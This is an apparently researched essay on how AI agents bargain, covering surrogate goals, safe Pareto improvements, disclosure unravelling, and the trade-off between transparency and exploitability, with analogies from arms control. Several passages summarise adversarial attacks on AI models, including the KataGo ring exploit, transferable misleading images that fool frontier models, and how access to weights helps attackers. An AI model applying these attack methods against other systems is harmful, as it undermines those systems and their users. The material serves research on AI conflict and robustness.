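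The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from the same period, which are far weaker than current ones, and the models could only pay or refuse. It did not test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal.

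In an earlier trial, even strong models of that generation often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats. A threatener who knew this could have demanded money without being able to do any harm.

### Replacing the fight without changing the bargaining

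Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept for people who send representatives to bargain for them and can agree to change the representatives' goals. Another safe Pareto improvement is to replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have.

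Suppose the two states in the crisis model agree to draw lots for the whole prize, with even odds, whenever State 2 rejects a demand. If State 1 still demands 0.65 and the same types of State 2 still refuse, State 1's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.594 and State 2's from 0.378 to 0.406, because the lottery avoids the costs of war. The agreement does not require State 2 to reveal its cost of war.

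But refusing is now worth 0.5 to every type of State 2, so none has a reason to accept 0.35. If they all refuse, each state gets 0.5 on average, and State 1 is worse off than when some demands led to war. State 1 will therefore agree to the lottery only if it can verify that State 2's agent will keep bargaining as though a refusal meant war. State 2 has to disclose its agent's decision procedure to prove this, and an inspector who can run copies of the agent might also discover its cost of war.

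Some arrangements need less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that both claim a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or only announce its claim. The countries agree in advance what to do for every pair of choices, and then each writes its choice on paper instead of acting on it at once.

| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs under the agreement |
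|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −5.5 each |

In the first two rows, every payoff under the agreement is 0.6 times the original plus 2. The last row is somewhat harsher than this rule implies (−5.5 instead of −4), but each country's best response to either choice by the other is unchanged, so neither has an obvious reason to choose differently. If they choose as before, neither ends up worse off. The agreement has to keep some risk of war for the threat to count, so if both write "navy", they go to war with probability 5/8 and otherwise settle for joint control. A probability of 1/2 would give exactly −4. Each side can check afterwards whether the other kept its promise, so neither needs to inspect how the other makes decisions.

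Agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, or make higher demands because they expect conflict to be less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies that each agent would have its own reasons to adopt, and that guarantee each agent at least as much as it would get from its least preferred efficient deal. If two AIs would both rather yield to any demand than be destroyed, this guarantee rules out mutual destruction. It requires that agents choose their commitments independently, can verify each other's commitments, and expect that adopting such a strategy will not make the other side bargain harder. Even then, an agent could have to give up nearly everything, because the guarantee is only as good as its least preferred efficient deal.

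## Weak points exposed by inspection

Anything that proves a party's strength may also show an opponent where to strike. A strike, like a threat, can leave the party with less than its walk-away point. Never giving in makes threats against the party pointless, but it doesn't protect the party from a strike that profits the attacker.

### Proof of strength that reveals a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries that both claim a territory. Country 1 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 considers both places equally likely. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. It gains if it picks the right place but loses more if it picks the wrong one, so it will not attack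 on a guess. Country 2 can prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they will also find the weak point.

In this illustrative example, the territory is worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so war is worth 0.5 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 0.3 chance that country 2 is strong.

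Country 1 has two sensible offers. Both types accept 0.5, which leaves country 1 with 0.5. Only a weak country 2 accepts 0.2, which leaves country 1 with 0.8, but a strong one fights, and war against a strong opponent is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to country 1. If q is the chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer gives country 1 an average of

(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 0.3 = 0.8 − 0.5q.

The low offer is worth more than 0.5 to country 1 whenever q is below 0.6. Here q is 0.3 and the low offer is worth 0.65, so country 1 takes the risk and offers 0.2. A strong country 2 fights for an expected 0.5, and the war destroys 0.2.

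*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, gives the general threshold as (p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c_1 + c_2), where p_S and p_W are country 2's chances of winning when strong and when weak, and c_1 and c_2 are the costs of war. With the low offer, country 1 gains 0.3 if its opponent is weak and loses 0.2 if its opponent is strong, so the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the costs of war were lower, country 1 would risk the low offer even at a higher probability of facing a strong opponent.

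Now suppose a strike on the weak point would lower country 2's payoff by 0.05. If a strong country 2 admits inspectors, country 1 offers it 0.5, and country 2 accepts. Country 1 then strikes.

| | Country 1 | Strong country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, war | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Inspection, peace and a strike | 0.50 plus its gain from the strike | 0.45 | More than 0.95 |
| Inspection, peace and no strike | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

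A strong country 2 does better by fighting for 0.5 than by settling for 0.45, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead. A weak country 2 would refuse them too, so country 1 learns nothing from a refusal.

A loss of 0.001 would have the same effect as a loss of 0.05. After an inspection, country 1 offers a strong country 2 exactly what war is worth to it, so country 2 gains nothing from disclosure to offset even a tiny loss. The size of the loss would matter if country 2 kept part of the surplus. If the two countries split the surplus evenly after the inspection, country 2 would get 0.6 and accept any loss below 0.1 to avoid a war.

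Country 1 would also like to avoid this war, since it gets only 0.3 from fighting. It could promise to leave the weak point alone, but once it had the inspectors' report it would gain by breaking the promise, and nothing in the example makes the promise binding.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI agents could face the same problem. To prove one fact about itself, an agent might have to share its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts. That would expose everything else, including information that others could exploit.

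### Strategies that are safe to publish

Exploitability is how much an opponent gains by knowing an agent's strategy exactly and playing the best reply to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can reduce its exploitability to zero.

Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night and a thief can break into one. The thief gets $2,000 from the first warehouse or $1,000 from the second, but nothing from the guarded one. If the guard chooses at random each night, protecting the first warehouse two thirds of the time, the thief averages $667 from either. This is the guard's minimax strategy, which makes the thief's highest possible average as low as possible.

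The guard could post these odds on the door, and a thief who read them still could not average more than $667. Even without reading them, the thief could guarantee himself that average by choosing the first warehouse one third of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has strategies like these.

Most other strategies are safe only while they stay secret. If the guard protects each warehouse half the time, a thief who knows this always goes to the first and averages $1,000. The strategy's exploitability is therefore $333.

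Even a guard who uses the minimax strategy has to keep each night's choice secret. A thief who could see it would always go to the other warehouse and average $1,333. Country 2 has a similar problem. It would lose nothing by confirming that its weak point is equally likely to be in either place, but an inspection reveals where it actually is.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) studied attacks that alter images slightly so that an AI model misclassifies them. They measured how much a defender loses by revealing whether it uses an ordinary model or one trained to resist such attacks. The attacker never sees the defender's model and prepares the images on a stand-in. The attack usually works better if the stand-in is the same kind of model as the defender's.

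In one case, the defender does best by secretly using the ordinary model about 22% of the time, and the attacker can cause 36.07% of images to be misclassified. If the defender must choose one model and reveal it, it always uses the attack-resistant model, and the figure rises to 36.41%. Revealing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points. The harm is small partly because the attacker learns only one fact about the model.

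The minimax guarantee is much less useful in bargaining, which is not a zero-sum game. In the crisis model, it secures State 2 only its war payoff.

### Superhuman Go programs with a weak point

In the board game Go, both players see every move, so a perfect player could publish its whole strategy without needing to randomise. Nobody can calculate perfect play, but a program that beats every human might seem close to it.

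Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that a superhuman Go program can still be highly exploitable. They trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and it won more than 97% of its games. The attacker led KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that amateur players easily learn to see. It won this way even though it did not play well in general. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

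KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won up to 92% of its games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Tseng and colleagues also tried their own defence, training an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds.

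The table shows how new attackers fared against both defences. A program that searches further ahead before each move is harder to beat. KataGo is already superhuman with 64 search steps per move, so every defender in the table played above human level.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Trick that does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
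| Practice positions, December 2023 | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped, since no new attacker matched the original 97% win rate. But training the attacker with the 81% win rate still took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. A third defence, which replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions.

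These attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position they chose, but they could not read its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An inspector who tests copies of State 2's negotiating agent to find its limit has much the same access. A few dozen test offers might reveal only the limit, but an inspector who could run millions of tests might also train an attacker. Capping the number of tests should therefore reduce the danger, and Fenaux and colleagues expect query limits to block most attacks that rely on queries.

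### How much access to weights or code helps an attacker

Attacks on a model usually work better when the attacker has its weights. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports that one kind of attack on image classifiers succeeded more than 80% of the time against a model whose internals the attacker knew, but less than 4% of the time against other models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) also found that attackers did better with an exact copy of a model than with a stand-in they had trained themselves. However, an approximate copy could be just as useful as an exact one, so withholding a few details may not protect a model much.

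Keeping the weights secret does not always stop an attack, though. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes misleading images that researchers made with an openly available model, without querying the target models. The images fooled GPT-5 93% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time. When models share weaknesses, an agent has less to lose by opening itself to inspection, because an attacker can find many of its weak points by studying other models.

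Security engineers have long argued that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that an enemy should be able to steal a military cipher system without causing trouble. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on secrecy because any flaws are still there to be found, and secrecy keeps out people who might have helped fix them.

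Openness therefore works best when the owner can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. AI is speeding up both repair and exploitation. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of possible flaws found by AI to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves developers less time to fix it.

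An agent that lets a rival inspect it during a crisis gets few of these benefits. The only people examining it may be those who want to exploit it, and it may have no time for repairs, which may not work anyway. After KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the program's training in February 2024, Tseng and colleagues still trained another attacker that beat it. Kerckhoffs's advice suits ciphers because their users can keep a short key secret and change it if an enemy learns it, but Country 2 cannot change its weak point so easily.

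### Arms inspections that reveal too much

Governments face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement's inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state does not try it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal.

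Suppose a state would cheat unless inspections had at least a 70% chance of catching it, but any inspections with more than a 50% chance would expose enough to make attacking it worthwhile. No level of inspection would then deter cheating without inviting an attack. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, Coe and Vaynman's model implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was no longer worth it.

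Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

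Recordings captured after the invasion support this account of Iraq's motives. In them, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is harder to establish, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

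The naval treaty from the Washington conference of 1921–22 avoided this problem because it needed no inspections. Spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain refused them, partly to hide how low its military stocks had fallen. A British minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

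One reply is that the conflict between the two requirements depends on how the inspections work, which negotiators can change. When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed banning intermediate-range missiles, in 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed, and they signed a treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman use this case to support their theory, since a deal became possible once inspections revealed less. It also shows that governments can sometimes get around the trade-off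 when they want an agreement.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the difficulty of verifying an arms control deal matters only once both sides are open to one, and doubts that they are today.

Deciding how much verification is enough is also partly a political choice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, rather than a number from seismologists. A more tolerant government could have accepted less intrusive inspections.

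Daley expects the same dispute over any agreement to monitor the training of advanced AI. Large data centres are easy to see, but a monitor checking how a country uses its chips might also learn how quickly that country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Cryptographic methods might prove that a training run complied with the agreement without revealing how it worked. But AI is making it easier to draw conclusions from small amounts of data, including data collected years earlier. The inspected state may respond to better monitoring by sharing less, which leaves the other side with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

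## Why an agent may stay silent even when disclosure would prevent war

In the crisis model, State 2 could prevent war by proving c, its cost of war, but this would also let State 1 take the whole surplus. State 2 may therefore have a reason to stay silent even if war follows, although a well-known argument in economics implies that such silence cannot last.

### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument around 1980. Suppose five people are selling used cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each owner can prove what the car is worth or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect a car to be worth.

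If nobody proves anything, every car sells for the average, $3,000. The owners of the two best cars can get more by proving what their cars are worth, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent owner's car is worth at most $3,000, so they pay only $2,000, the average of the remaining three. The owner of the $3,000 car then proves its value too. That lowers the price of an unproven car to $1,500, so the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the worst car remains, and buyers can work out its value from its owner's silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) describes this process, known as unravelling, as the standard prediction for games of this kind.

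In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who earns more the more he sells, and who can hide facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer's estimate of the product's quality can never be lower than the full facts justify, because the salesman would then reveal them. It also can't be too high on average, because a rational buyer allows for the salesman's motives. An estimate that is never too low and not too high on average must match the facts every time, so the salesman hides nothing that matters. The buyer shows "extreme skepticism" by assuming that he withholds a fact only if it is bad.

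Proof has to be cheap enough for this to work. If an inspection cost $300, the owner of the $2,000 car would still rather pay for it and clear $1,700 than accept $1,500. At $600, the owner would clear only $1,400 and might stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states more generally that a cost rules out full unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosure. Small costs matter more when neighbouring types are nearly alike. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), people can pay to certify how recent their information is. An extra day matters less as information ages, so if certification costs anything, people with the oldest information do not certify it.

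Buyers must also know that a silent owner could have proved the car's value. If some owners have no paperwork, silence may mean only that. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that full disclosure stops being an equilibrium when the listener is unsure what the informed side knows. (In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour.)

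*Withholding Verifiable Information* cites earlier work showing that unravelling can also stop when buyers have limited choices. If every car had a fixed price of $2,500, buyers would accept a car from a silent owner, since the average car is worth $3,000. The owner of the best car would then have no reason to prove its value.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An inspector might have to reason the same way about a complicated AI system if its owner chose which tests to run.

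Unravelling also happens only if someone in every silent group gains by disclosing. The owner of the $5,000 car gains because buyers compete for the car. State 2 does not gain by disclosing c, because it faces a single opponent, which will then leave it with only its war payoff.

### Three equilibria of the crisis model

Suppose State 2 can either prove its cost of war, c, exactly or say nothing before State 1 makes its demand. If it proves c, it gets 0.5 − c. If it says nothing, State 1 demands 0.65. Types with c below 0.15 then fight and also get 0.5 − c, so disclosure would not change their payoff. Types with c above 0.15 accept and get 0.35, so each would lose c − 0.15 by disclosing.

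Fear of exploitation keeps the weak types silent, but they would not have fought anyway. The tough types, which do fight, have no information rent to lose by disclosing, but they may stay silent because they have nothing to gain from it either. This indifference allows very different equilibria.

| Who discloses | State 1's demand if State 2 is silent | Chance of war | State 1's average payoff | State 2's average payoff |
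|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Only types below 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Every type | 0.90 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

If every type stays silent, the outcome is the same as under secrecy. No type can do better by disclosing, so silence is an equilibrium even though State 1 would believe any proof it saw.

If only the types below 0.15 disclose, war disappears. State 1 now knows that a silent State 2 is weak, but it still demands 0.65. The types that disclosed would have refused 0.65 anyway, so they never affected its decision about whether to ask for more. Demanding 0.66 would gain State 1 0.01 from 96% of the silent types, or 0.0096 on average. The other 4% would fight, and State 1 would lose 0.25 in each of those wars, or 0.01 on average. With this disclosure, State 1 gains the 0.066 that wars used to destroy, and no type of State 2 is worse off.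 If only some of the types below 0.15 disclose, the chance of war lies between 0 and 0.375.

In the equilibrium where every type discloses, State 1 responds to silence by assuming that State 2 has c = 0.4 and demanding 0.9. If a type with a lower c stayed silent, it would refuse this demand and get its war payoff, which is also what it gets by disclosing. The states avoid war, but State 2 loses all of its information rent, an average of 0.078. Unravelling would produce this outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a condition for it from Jeanne Hagenbach and colleagues, which is that there must be no circle of types in which each would rather pass for the next. The crisis model meets this condition, since each type would like to pass for a tougher one and none gains by passing for a weaker one. But the condition does not rule out the other two equilibria.

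Lawmakers have worried about a similar outcome in insurance. If customers may show insurers their genetic test results, those who don't may seem to be hiding something. In 2008, the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on such tests. Ali and colleagues find that the option to disclose can leave customers better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium arises. They argue that both outcomes are possible because, as in the crisis model, no type strictly gains by revealing itself completely.

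Full disclosure also breaks down if some State 2s cannot prove c. Suppose one in a hundred State 2s, regardless of type, has an agent that nobody can inspect. If all the others disclosed, State 1 would know that any silent State 2 had such an agent and would demand 0.65 from it. Any State 2 with c above 0.15 would then stay silent to get 0.35. The equilibrium in which the tough types disclose is more robust. State 1 still demands 0.65 from a silent State 2, and it fights only the tough types that cannot prove c. If a fifth of State 2s cannot prove c, the chance of war is 0.075.

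### When peace depends on a tie

In both peaceful equilibria, the types that would otherwise fight get exactly as much by disclosing as by going to war. Suppose that proving c lowers State 2's payoff by 0.001, perhaps because other rivals learn something from the proof. Every type can still get 0.5 − c by staying silent and fighting if necessary, but disclosing now gives it only 0.499 − c. No type discloses, and the chance of war returns to 0.375. A State 2 with c = 0.1 gains 0.001 by staying silent, while State 1 gets 0.4 from the resulting war instead of 0.6 from a deal. In the car market, a small cost did not stop unravelling because the owners of good cars stood to gain much more than that by disclosing.

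If proof were free and State 1 left State 2 with even 0.001 more than its war payoff, all the tough types would disclose. State 1 would be willing to promise this extra amount in advance, but once it knew c, it would gain by breaking the promise.

Some theorists assume that a party with nothing to lose by telling the truth will tell it. Ali and colleagues apply a version of this assumption, known as truth-leaning, to a model in which a seller sets a price, and find that every remaining equilibrium wastes none of the surplus. In the crisis model, the assumption would rule out the equilibrium with war. Developers could make it more realistic for an AI agent by training the agent to disclose in such cases. But a slight preference for honesty would not outweigh a larger loss from disclosure.

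State 2 may remain indifferent between proving c and staying silent even if it has more bargaining power. If a coin toss decides which side makes the final offer, proving c matters only when State 1 wins the toss, and State 1 then takes the whole surplus as before. Ali and colleagues make the same point about a buyer and a seller.

The tie disappears if the two states split the surplus evenly whenever both know c. A State 2 with c = 0.1 would then get 0.5 by disclosing instead of 0.4 by fighting, and one with c = 0.3 would get 0.4 instead of the 0.35 it gets under secrecy. Every type except the weakest would gain from disclosing, so silence would unravel much as it does in the car market. Exploitation after disclosure therefore contributes to war by removing the tough types' reason to prove they are tough.

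DiGiovanni and Clifton overlook this tie when they discuss a version of their territorial dispute in which country 2 has no weak point. They write that a strong country 2 prefers to prove its strength, so country 1 can take a refusal as a sign of weakness. But under their payoffs, country 1 would offer a country 2 that proved its strength exactly its war payoff, which is 0.5 with the numbers used earlier for that dispute. A strong country 2 is therefore indifferent between proving its strength and refusing, and war remains possible even though inspectors would find nothing to exploit. Their conclusion would hold if country 1 offered a strong country 2 even slightly more than its war payoff.

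Another of their examples shows that unravelling can stop partway even when some types do gain by disclosing. A village has warriors camped on a mountain, and an attacker must decide where to drop paratroopers. Two coordinates between 0 and 1 describe each position, and the smaller one is its height. The attacker wants to land close to the warriors, while the village wants the paratroopers to land as high as possible. The village can prove any true claim about the warriors' position, and proving it does not in itself lower the village's payoff.

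Villages whose warriors are above 0.38 on both coordinates reveal their positions. The attacker doesn't know where the other villages' warriors are, so it aims for their average position, which is 0.38 on both coordinates. Each silent village has at least one coordinate at or below 0.38, often with a much larger second one, so the attacker lands at least as high as the village's warriors on that lower coordinate. None of these villages gains by revealing its position, so unravelling stops. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that some of them end up in fights when a deal would have left both sides better off.

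### Inability, unwillingness and secrets that come as a package

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when research could make costly fights between AGIs less likely. In the series' essay on the causes of conflict, Clifton distinguishes several reasons why an agent might not disclose information that would prevent a fight.

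An agent may be unable to disclose, for example because proving how willing it is to fight would take too much computation. Or it may be able to disclose but have no incentive to, like the tough types in the crisis model. An agent may also be willing to reveal one fact but unable to do so without revealing others. For example, a country may be able to prove its strength only by exposing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a similar example of a company that withholds harmless information because releasing it would give away a secret technology.

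Each reason calls for a different remedy. Better methods of proof would help an agent that cannot disclose, and more selective methods would help one that cannot disclose only part of what it knows. Neither would be enough in the crisis model, where State 2 can already prove c perfectly, without spending resources or revealing anything else, but its tough types need a reason to do so. Clifton adds that if agents could make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments, an equilibrium without waste would always exist, so agents would fail to disclose on such terms only if they were unable to.

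More capable AI systems might overcome some of these obstacles, but Clifton suggests that they could become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings or design more transparent successors. Even systems with those abilities might not use them if redesigning themselves would take long enough for a rival to get ahead.

An opponent often cannot tell which of these reasons explains a refusal. American officials treated Iraq's refusal as evidence of weapons, though it may have been about Saddam Hussein's own safety, and their suspicion contributed to a war. Unravelling promotes peace only if the suspected party has proof that it is willing to disclose.

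### When the power to disclose does harm

In the crisis model, State 2 can lose its information rent if it is able to prove c, but this ability never makes war more likely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a similar ability leads to a worse attack. The paper is mainly about whether an AI that gives public advice can help a defender without also helping an attacker.

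A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives both sides' payoffs.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
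| No attack | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It therefore launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows this, so it takes the AI's silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender then gets −10, and would get the same if the AI proved the weakness. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI does the best it can for the defender at every step.

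A strong defender strictly gains from disclosure here, unlike in the crisis model, so the AI cannot protect weak defenders by staying silent. Disclosure raises the attacker's average payoff from 1.5 to 2.5, but the two sides' combined payoff falls from 3.5 to −1 because disclosure prevents only a small attack on strong defenders while provoking a large one on weak ones.

The example proves only that such cases exist. Its payoff of −10 makes the harm look large, but with the other payoffs unchanged, the defender is worse off on average whenever a weak defender would get less than 1 from a major attack.

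Even information given privately can hurt the agent who receives it. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, the AI tells only the defender which of two equally likely situations the defender is in. The attacker expects the defender to be well informed and changes its move, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

In both examples, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Without that commitment, the AI will disclose information whenever doing so helps at the time, and the attacker will plan for it.

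### Choosing an opaque system in advance

A government or company could make such a commitment by building an agent that nobody can inspect. Suppose State 2's designers must choose between an opaque agent and a transparent one before anyone knows c. An opaque agent earns 0.378 on average. A transparent one earns the same if only the tough types disclose, or if nobody does, but 0.300 if State 1 takes silence as a sign that c is 0.4. The designers never gain from transparency, so if they think there is any chance that State 1 will interpret silence this way, they should choose opacity, even though it leaves a 37.5% chance of war.

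Opacity protects State 2 only if State 1 can see that it is real and permanent. If State 1 suspects that the agent could open itself to inspection but chooses not to, it may infer that war would be costly for State 2. The designers must also choose opacity before they learn c. If they already know that war would be very costly for State 2, choosing an opaque agent amounts to staying silent, and State 1 can draw the same inference. A real government usually has some idea of its own strength, so its rivals may suspect that it chose an opaque agent to hide weakness.

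Today's neural networks are opaque, which gives their owners some excuse for staying silent, because a rival cannot assume that an agent that proves nothing is deliberately hiding something. If tools for inspecting AI systems improve, this excuse will become less convincing, and owners may come under more pressure to disclose.

State 1 could also pay State 2 to build a transparent agent. Suppose both expect every type to disclose if the agent is transparent. State 1 then gains 0.144 on average from transparency and State 2 loses 0.078, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. They would have to agree on it before State 2 learns its cost of war, c. A State 2 that knew c was 0.4 would lose 0.25 from transparency and turn down any payment in that range, and State 1 might infer from the refusal that State 2 was weak.

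## Disclosing a range instead of the exact value

In the crisis model so far, State 2 could either prove its exact cost of war, c, or prove nothing. It could also prove that c lies in a range, such as below 0.15. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, use a simple market to show how much difference this can make.

A buyer's value for a good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only she knows it. The good costs the seller nothing, and he names a final price. If she reveals nothing, he charges 1/2, which earns him 1/4 on average, more than any other price would. She then declines to buy half the time, and her average gain is 1/8.

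Letting the buyer prove her exact value does not help her. Suppose the seller charged only 0.4 to a buyer who proves nothing. Any buyer with a value above 0.4 would then stay silent, because if she proved her value, the seller would charge her all of it. The seller would earn 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average at a price of 0.4, but 0.25 at a price of 0.5, so he would raise the price. The same argument rules out charging silent buyers any price below 0.5, so no buyer can do better than she would without disclosure. If every buyer reveals her value, the seller takes the whole surplus.

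### Proving a range to a single seller

Now suppose the buyer can prove that her value lies in any range that contains it. In one equilibrium, buyers with values above 1/2 prove that their value is between 1/2 and 1, the next group proves that it is between 1/4 and 1/2, the next between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. The seller charges the lowest value in each range, and every buyer accepts.

| What the buyer can prove | Sales that fall through | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
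|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Her exact value, and every buyer does | None | 0 | 1/2 |
| A range, as described above | None | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The seller charges only the lowest value in the range because a higher price would lose him too many sales. If he knows that the buyer's value is between 0.25 and 0.5, a price of 0.25 always sells and earns 0.25. A price of 0.30 sells only 80% of the time and earns 0.24 on average. In general, the lowest value in a range is his best price as long as it is at least half the highest.

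A buyer whose value is 0.6 would like to prove that it is between 1/4 and 1/2, but she can't because that is false. She could prove a range that does contain her value, such as 0.55 to 0.65, but the seller would then assume she is at the top of it and charge 0.65. No buyer gains by leaving her group to prove her exact value, since even the buyer at the bottom of a range already pays no more than her value. The groups therefore don't unravel the way silence does in the used-car market.

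No other set of ranges gives the buyer a higher average gain. Suppose the top range runs from λ to 1, where λ must be at least 1/2. Buyers with values below λ face the same problem on a smaller scale, so the lowest possible average price, P, satisfies P = λ(1 − λ) + λ²P, which simplifies to P = λ/(1 + λ). This is smallest at λ = 1/2, where the average price is 1/3. The good is worth 1/2 on average, which leaves the buyer an average gain of 1/6.

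### Ending the war with three ranges

The same method works in the crisis model. If State 1 knows only that c lies between 0 and b, its best demand is 0.5 + (b − 0.1)/2, or 0.5 if b is 0.1 or less. Under secrecy b is 0.4, so State 1 demands 0.65 and every type with c below 0.15 fights.

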